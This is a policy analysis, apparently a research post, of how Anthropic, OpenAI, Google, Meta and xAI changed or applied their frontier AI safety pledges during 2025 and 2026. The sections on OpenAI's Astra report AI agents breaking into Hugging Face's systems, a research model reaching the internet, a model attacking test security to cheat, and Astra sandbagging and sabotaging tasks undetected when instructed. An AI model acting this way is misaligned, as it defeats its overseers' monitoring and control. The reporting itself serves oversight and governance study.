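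On 30 November Amodei announced the delay in a second essay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

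Nothing in the current policy appears to have required this. The duty to delay applies if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe, and Amodei himself wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay differs from the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 in several ways:

| | Pause promised in 2023 | Delay of November 2026 |
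|---|---|---|
| Why it starts | A model comes close to the next level before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic decides that it wants better security and alignment |
| How long it lasts | Until the safeguards are in place | At least six weeks |
| What ends it | Anthropic meets a standard set out in its policy | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| How Anthropic can end it early | By amending the policy, with the board's approval | By deciding to |

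The delay still sets Anthropic back. If the company is three months ahead of a competitor, six weeks uses up half its lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may or may not count as extended, but it is more than many critics expected from a company without a binding rule.

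Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests investors did not consider the delay very damaging, though other news may have affected the price. The company was also under pressure from AI safety researchers and protesters. A developer can therefore have good commercial and reputational reasons to wait a few weeks, but these reasons could disappear if a competitor released a much better model in December.

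The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its original promise. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old standard could take years. In his new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of pause commitment, but it depends entirely on what the company believes, and outsiders could not test whether a pause was due.

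Amodei wants legislation to require developers to slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. He describes the company's voluntary measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic could start by writing into its policy that it will delay training by six weeks whenever its safeguards are behind schedule. This would be much weaker than its 2023 promise, but the company has now shown that it can manage such a delay.

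## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model rated Critical

Before any of its models had clearly crossed an upper threshold, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI kept a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September 2026 it announced that its model Astra had reached the level at which the promise applied. It released Astra to the public two days later. Few developers have said so plainly that a model had reached a limit they set themselves. However, in April 2025 OpenAI had loosened its rules for what must happen when a model reaches that level.

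### The limits of 2023

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company planned to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. Staff would test the model without safeguards and then run the same tests with the safeguards in place. The second score set two limits:

- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below.
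- It could develop a model further only if it scored high or below, although safety work could continue.

A forecast was enough to trigger these limits. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff project that a model in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards can keep its score at High or below, and a qualified outside auditor confirms the result if the company can find one.

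OpenAI called its levels "speculative", and early readers thought some of them were too high. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but worried that a model could do irreparable damage before it counted as critical. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

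In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still described both limits as current practice. OpenAI replaced the limits about two months later.

### The revision of April 2025

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The model scores medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with High capability |
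| Further development | The model scores high or below with safeguards | OpenAI halts development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards, which must then sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity, four kinds of weapon, persuasion, autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other times | At a chosen point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
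| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning if attackers could do it too, for example if OpenAI publishes the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants this and the testing is feasible |
| Competitors | No provision | OpenAI may relax its safeguards under certain conditions |

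"High" and "Critical" now describe what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI describes in a safeguards report how a model could cause severe harm, which safeguards block each route and how well they work. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, though OpenAI gives no figure for how small it must be.

The company called its old method of repeating the tests on the protected model "flawed", which is a reasonable criticism. A protected model might refuse every question in a test and get a low score, then answer the same questions once someone finds a jailbreak. The score also doesn't change if a team spots attackers and closes their accounts within an hour, even if this prevents real attacks.

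But OpenAI could have improved how it measured its safeguards and still set a limit. For instance, it could have required that a team of experts fail to get help with a complete attack after 500 hours. Outsiders could then have checked the result against the requirement. Under the new test, they can see the evidence OpenAI chooses to publish and the company's judgment that it is sufficient.

OpenAI also made this redefinition quietly. Its change log explained that it had removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although medium was the highest score at which it could release a model. The log also mentioned the flawed method, but OpenAI did not tell readers that the two limits were gone, either there or in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The timing counts in OpenAI's favour, because it reported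 that none of its models could yet pose a severe risk in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. However, it also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of building models that could.

### Persuasion and fine-tuned models

OpenAI was much more open about persuasion, which it listed as a removed category in both the log and the announcement. It had decided to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of persuasion's dangers needed society-wide solutions. It would address the rest through its guidelines for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

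Persuasion is harder to measure than hacking, but OpenAI was worried about elections in 2023, and a country cannot easily undo an election that a manipulative model has swung. In the framework's first worked example, OpenAI held back a model that had scored high in persuasion until safeguards brought it down to medium. The measures that replaced the category restrict how models behave and what customers do with them, but not when OpenAI can release a model, however persuasive it is.

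The change to fine-tuning drew sharper criticism. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, can make the model much better at a particular task. Since April 2025, OpenAI has promised to approximate what an attacker with the expected level of access could get out of a model. It still tests a version that almost never refuses, but a model that rarely refuses is not necessarily good at the task. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, 40% once it stops refusing and 60% after fine-tuning on past attacks. If 50% indicates High capability, only the fine-tuned version reaches it.

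When the revision came out, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was quietly reducing its safety commitments. He noted that its list of changes did not mention that it had backed off testing fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

Adler was right about the change log, where the relevant entry promises "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities but doesn't mention fine-tuning. The log also doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped the rule on testing after each doubling of compute and weakened its promise on outside checks. Testing without fine-tuning makes sense when the users are customers who can't retrain the model. It is less suited to judging the risk from theft, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model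 as they like, and OpenAI uses these same tests to decide how well it must protect the weights.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic did. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

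1. The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove it.

The third condition goes beyond anything in Anthropic's clause, but a weak filter would satisfy it if the rival had almost no safeguards. The first condition is more demanding, though it too depends on how dangerous the world already is. If attackers can already get help from a rival's model, a second poorly protected model may add only a little risk, and a third even less, so each developer could truthfully say that it had barely changed the total risk.

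OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from other companies' models. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging this step publicly. It did not invoke the clause in its September 2026 announcements about Astra, and outsiders cannot tell from them how much competitors' models influenced its judgement.

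### The wording of the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, one on zero-day exploits (attacks through software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and the other on complete attacks against hardened targets (systems with strong defences).

| Condition | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without human intervention, the model finds and develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels | "across all software projects" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | As in 2025 |
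| Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish | Included | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The 2025 wording made the first condition easier to meet, because it requires a model to break into many hardened systems rather than all software. A model that can defeat browsers and operating systems may still fail on an obscure factory controller. It is hard to see how anyone could have shown that a model met the old condition. So in one revision, OpenAI lowered its strictest threshold, as its early critics had wanted, and loosened the rules for models that crossed it. The lower threshold isn't in the change log either.

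OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged as Astra approached it. In August and September 2026, the company repeated the 2025 conditions almost word for word. Anthropic, by contrast, had reworded its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to start working on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, but did not require it to tell the public before release.

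On 1 September OpenAI went further and said that Astra met the threshold. It had run automated tests and had security experts examine the model. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In the sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

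OpenAI could have read its own threshold more leniently and used any of several gaps to put off the Critical label. Two or three pieces of software are arguably not "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement doesn't specify how much the experts guided the model or which of the two conditions it met. In plain language, OpenAI described Astra as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than "without human intervention".

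The Critical rating meant that OpenAI had to build more safeguards and make a decision that outsiders could criticise, although such a rating also advertises how capable a model is. Karnofsky had described enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models were below their thresholds. OpenAI presumably felt similar pressure but still declared that its model had reached the threshold. This may have been easier because, by then, the company believed it had the safeguards it needed to release the model.

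### The work that OpenAI paused

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. Earlier that summer, during a hacking test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described several overlapping pauses, and the company gave further details on 1 September. Two of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

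| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which leading models could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra without the new security controls | 7 August | As each project met the requirements, with many still waiting on 18 August |
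| A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | No date given | Still on hold on 1 September |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns before. The article also noted that the framework committed the company to a pause at the Critical level, so readers might assume that reaching this level caused the two-week pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and served to secure its training systems. It did not publish the pause's start and end dates, but if the pause began before 7 August, Astra's test results cannot have triggered it.

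The connection is much clearer for the Astra work that stopped on 7 August, because OpenAI announced that pause with the test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

OpenAI reported that the new security measures had been very costly and caused major delays. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

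### Safeguards and the release

OpenAI wanted safeguards for a model like Astra against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and used separate classifiers to catch those that got through. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about an even chance of getting past the model's own refusals within eight tries, so OpenAI needed the other layers. It also tightened the rules for accounts that looked risky and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to follow this with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

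OpenAI monitored Astra's reasoning and behaviour whenever it used tools, to catch unauthorised actions. It also created tests in which models could cheat on a very hard hacking task by attacking the security systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to, Astra could deliberately perform badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes sabotage a task without alerting the monitors. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring only if Astra behaves as well when nobody is testing it, and monitoring was one of OpenAI's main ways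 of checking that.

The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework would have led to different demands if Astra counted as Critical under both:

| Date | 2023 version | 2025 version | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Critical level possible | If this counts as a forecast, stop all but safety work until the model can score high or below with safeguards | Start work on safeguards, and add protection during development if it forecasts the Critical level | Paused Astra work that lacked the new controls |
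| 1 September: Critical level reached | The same, plus reliable evidence that the model won't start such attacks on its own | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards, which must then sufficiently minimize the risk | Declared its safeguards sufficient for release, four days after restarting a large training run |
| 3 September: release | A score of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Released Astra broadly, with limits on advanced cyber work |

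The 2025 rule for development is hard to apply because OpenAI had never written a Critical standard. Its framework listed safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It did not do so in time, and instead described the necessary safeguards in the 1 September announcement, where it also reported that Astra's were good enough.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. Taken literally, "halt further development" covers all development, but the company stopped some projects and continued others under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and that by then it knew what safeguards the model needed. The duty to halt ends when OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, so the company can satisfy it by writing them down. It then has to judge whether they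 work well enough.

OpenAI therefore released Astra based on a judgement that the 2025 framework left to the company. Outsiders can't show that OpenAI broke the rule, because the rule sets no level of risk at which release is forbidden.

The 2023 limit would have been harder to meet. With its safeguards in place, the model could have scored medium if it made professional hackers more productive, but not if it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets on its own. The ordinary public version might have passed, since it refuses most such requests. The version with Daybreak Blue access, which produced some of OpenAI's published results, would have passed only if restricting it to trusted users counted as a safeguard, a possibility OpenAI had allowed for in 2023.

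During development, though, the 2023 version might have been more lenient. The published evidence about Astra closely matches that version's description of a *high* model, which could produce exploits against hardened targets without human help. Unless Astra also met the condition on whole attacks, OpenAI could have kept training it without a pause. So the 2025 revision probably made OpenAI slow Astra's training earlier but made the model easier to release.

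### Work on a new framework

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The 2025 version deals mainly with models about to be deployed, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. At the time, OpenAI closely monitored its largest training runs and its staff's use of leading models, but not every job where a model used tools. It promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

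Critics doubted that a better company policy would be enough. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Nick Moës, director of the AI governance organisation The Future Society, called self-policing the industry's structural weakness. He also warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down alone, Anthropic might replace it. Anthropic had used much the same argument to justify dropping its own pause commitment.

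OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 28 September in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

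1. The training team argues in writing that its training methods, containment and monitoring make the run safe.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on the weaknesses, and the training team responds.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.

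The veto in the guidelines would let one unconvinced reviewer stop a run. That would be a considerable change from the 2025 framework, under which the chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Just over three weeks before this pause, it had restarted its large training run after adding safeguards meant to prevent this kind of access. The incident is a reason to doubt that OpenAI could reliably judge whether its research safeguards were sufficient so soon after building them. It doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake,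 since the public version had different protections.

In the same account, published on 18 November, OpenAI set out its current safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the company's systems automatically stop a job if monitoring shows that a model has got online. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) highlights another measure, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could test that time limit, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

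OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" in late September, and it doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework therefore remains the main statement of its thresholds. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" in May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance.

In its 30 November essay on limiting superintelligence, OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry. Developers would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, would be one sign that it had reached a threshold. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, which is a sensible place to start after Astra. OpenAI has not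 yet proposed a figure for the first threshold or said what evidence a developer would need to pass.

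## Pledges to governments and which model releases they covered

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own safety policies, so they could rewrite them. Leading developers have also made promises to governments, in texts that no single company can amend. But a company can still decide that such a promise doesn't cover a particular model. In 2025 critics accused Google and OpenAI of doing this, and accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of missing a deadline it had set itself.

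### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine more companies joined later. Among other things, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety tests and the model's limitations.

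The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each new release. Suppose the best model of July 2023 scores 50 on some test, the best model on sale today scores 80, and a company releases one that scores 75. The company owes the public a report if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the day of release. Under the second reading, a developer could release any number of very capable second-best models without a report.

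Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

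That is a pause commitment, with no exception for what competitors do. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise without pausing by setting them high or raising them when a model gets close. The companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The Seoul text set no deadline for these reports, which left their due date open to dispute.

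### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, at first for paying subscribers and developers. Within days, anyone could use it in the free Gemini app. It was among the most capable models in the world, so it counted as "frontier" under either reading of the term, but Google published no model card with it.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered this an "experimental" release, wanted feedback before a full launch, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model's safety.

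Google published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller version on 28 April, both well before the model became generally available in June. The first card said little about dangerous capabilities and didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

In late August, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set deadlines for publishing its safety evaluations. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

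The MPs had the stronger case on the meaning of "release". "Experimental" describes how finished a product is, but a person who wants to misuse a model needs only access to it. The 2023 commitments did not exempt experimental versions, and Google explained its reading only after reporters noticed the missing card. Google had a better defence on timing. Neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a deadline for publishing test results, so it is hard to show that a card published after three weeks broke either promise, though in the meantime the public could use the model without being able to read about its risks.

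### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

Unlike Google, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 commitments did not cover its model, because they applied only to models more powerful than the "current" frontier. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, so the commitments covered it if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant April 2025, when OpenAI's own reasoning models were more capable. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision on similar grounds, writing that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, one of those reasoning models, in intelligence.

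Comparing a model with stronger ones already released is a sensible way to decide how much testing it needs. If a stronger model is already public and the company has tested it thoroughly, a weaker one will rarely add a new danger. The comparison works less well as a reason to publish nothing, because a weaker model can still be easier to jailbreak, and customers who build products on it need to know that. OpenAI partly addressed this objection on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, when it launched a web page of safety scores that included the model.

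### xAI's draft

xAI had signed in Seoul and published a framework in time for the Paris summit, but marked it as a draft. The document applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it did not cover Grok 3, which the company released a week later. xAI wrote that it expected to publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the date had passed without one.

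The final framework appeared on 20 August. In the meantime, xAI had released Grok 4, a much stronger model, without a finished framework or a model card.

| What the public was waiting for | Release or due date | First document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| A report on GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Safety scores on a web page, 14 May | 30 days |
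| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | Framework, 20 August | 102 days |
| A report on Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August | 42 days |

xAI's case is the simplest of the three because the company had set itself a date. A draft arguably satisfied the Seoul promise to publish a framework, but a draft that covers no existing model does very little, and the company then missed its own deadline for replacing it.

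Some signatories did less. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the original sixteen signatories. More than a year after the Paris deadline, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that each publish a full safety framework.

### When Google DeepMind and Meta would stop

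The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous depends on each company's own framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta have both changed theirs.

Google's first Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Google wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready, it would either put further deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as more precise testing. Later versions rely more on a review before release, in which a governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough. The current version also has a competitor clause for security.

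Meta's first framework, from February 2025, came closer to the Seoul wording. Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" level of risk until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level. However, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. Even a dangerous model arguably fell short of that level if a rival's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe.

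| | Seoul, May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | Safeguards can't keep risk below the company's threshold | At first, a model reaches a warning level before protections are ready; later, a governance body rejects the safety case for a release | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe |
| What stops | Development or deployment | At first, either one, unless other steps suffice; later, mainly deployment | Development |
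| Do rivals' models matter? | No exception for them | Yes, for the level of security | Yes, through the word "uniquely" |

A company can take account of its rivals and still claim to follow the Seoul text by defining its threshold as the *additional* risk from its own model, given the models that already exist. The governments that negotiated the text can hardly call this a breach, because they left the thresholds to the companies. But this definition removes most of the protection when several developers release dangerous models at about the same time. OpenAI's competitor clause raises the same problem. Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause is harder to reconcile with the Seoul wording, because the company can now go ahead in most circumstances even if it judges the risk to be high.

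According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse these changes. Its recommendations to Meta cover measurable thresholds, audits and whistleblowers, but not a pause. It also credits Meta with describing its risks in more detail and adding provisions on loss of control. The published case that Meta has retreated is therefore weaker than the case against the other companies.

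### Scoring compliance with the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific actions and scored each of the sixteen companies on the actions it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

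A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections they were looking for. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one with no protections. Companies have decent reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description of security measures can help a thief. But the researchers' conclusion still holds, because outsiders have no grounds for trusting a promise they cannot check. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

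The White House never specified what would count as keeping the commitments, so the study's researchers had to write their own test two years later. The companies could fairly object that they had never agreed to this test, but their best remedy would have been to write one themselves in 2023.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a much wider range of behavior. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. They worked from public documents and a survey of the companies, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

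| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Original Seoul signatory | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes, as Zhipu AI | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No | No |
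| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Yes | No |

An A is worth 4.0 and a D 1.0, so the average of about 1.3 is a D+. The reviewers called the weakened pause pledges "moving goalposts" and argued that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the seven reviewers, said companies had backed away from releasing systems only with safeguards that match their capabilities. He said they were now planning releases "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

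xAI's framework has some of the clearest numerical thresholds in the industry, but the institute reports that no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. The institute therefore considers the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the objection that a panel less worried about AI might have graded more generously. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers, including Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, are known for their concern about advanced AI. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one or two severe reviewers pulled an average down.

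Mistral made a different complaint, arguing to Axios that the index penalises its approach of publishing model weights and letting customers decide how to fine-tune the models and which safety controls to add. The complaint has some merit, since some of the safeguards for an open model are outside its developer's control. But a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, and Mistral had promised one in Seoul.

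The survey may also distort the ranking. The four companies that did not answer it took the last four places. Those four may have worse practices, or the others may have gained marks by supplying favorable evidence about themselves. Small differences in score also mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ the previous winter to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the usual boundary between the two.

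The index is also a limited measure of whether companies keep their word. It covers military contracts and current harms as well as promises, so a bad grade is not evidence of a broken promise. DeepSeek, for example, got an F without having signed anything in Seoul. But the panel's claim that companies redefined their milestones doesn't depend on the grades or on the panel's general outlook. Anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks, and for Anthropic and OpenAI the comparison supports the panel.

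### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The signing followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one.

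Trump published the text as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in this title just means AI. Trump ordered the federal government to use the term instead of "AI" on the same day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord therefore doesn't apply specifically to AI that surpasses people, which is what most researchers mean by the term.

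Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
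3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

Compared with the earlier pledges, the accord adds more checking but asks for less that anyone could fail:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those beyond the "current industry frontier" | Frontier models | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
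| What companies publish | A report on each significant release | A safety framework, how they follow it, and their models' capabilities and limitations | Nothing specified |
| Danger thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to stop | None | If safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | None |
| Outside checks | External testing of models | External testing of models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |

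The controls cover "training and deployment", so a company needs them whether or not it considers a model released, and Google could not avoid them by calling a model experimental. But the accord still doesn't define "frontier", so OpenAI could repeat its argument about GPT-4.1. A company could also find during training that a model is extremely dangerous, report this accurately to its board, and then release the model without breaking the accord.

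#### What "independent" means

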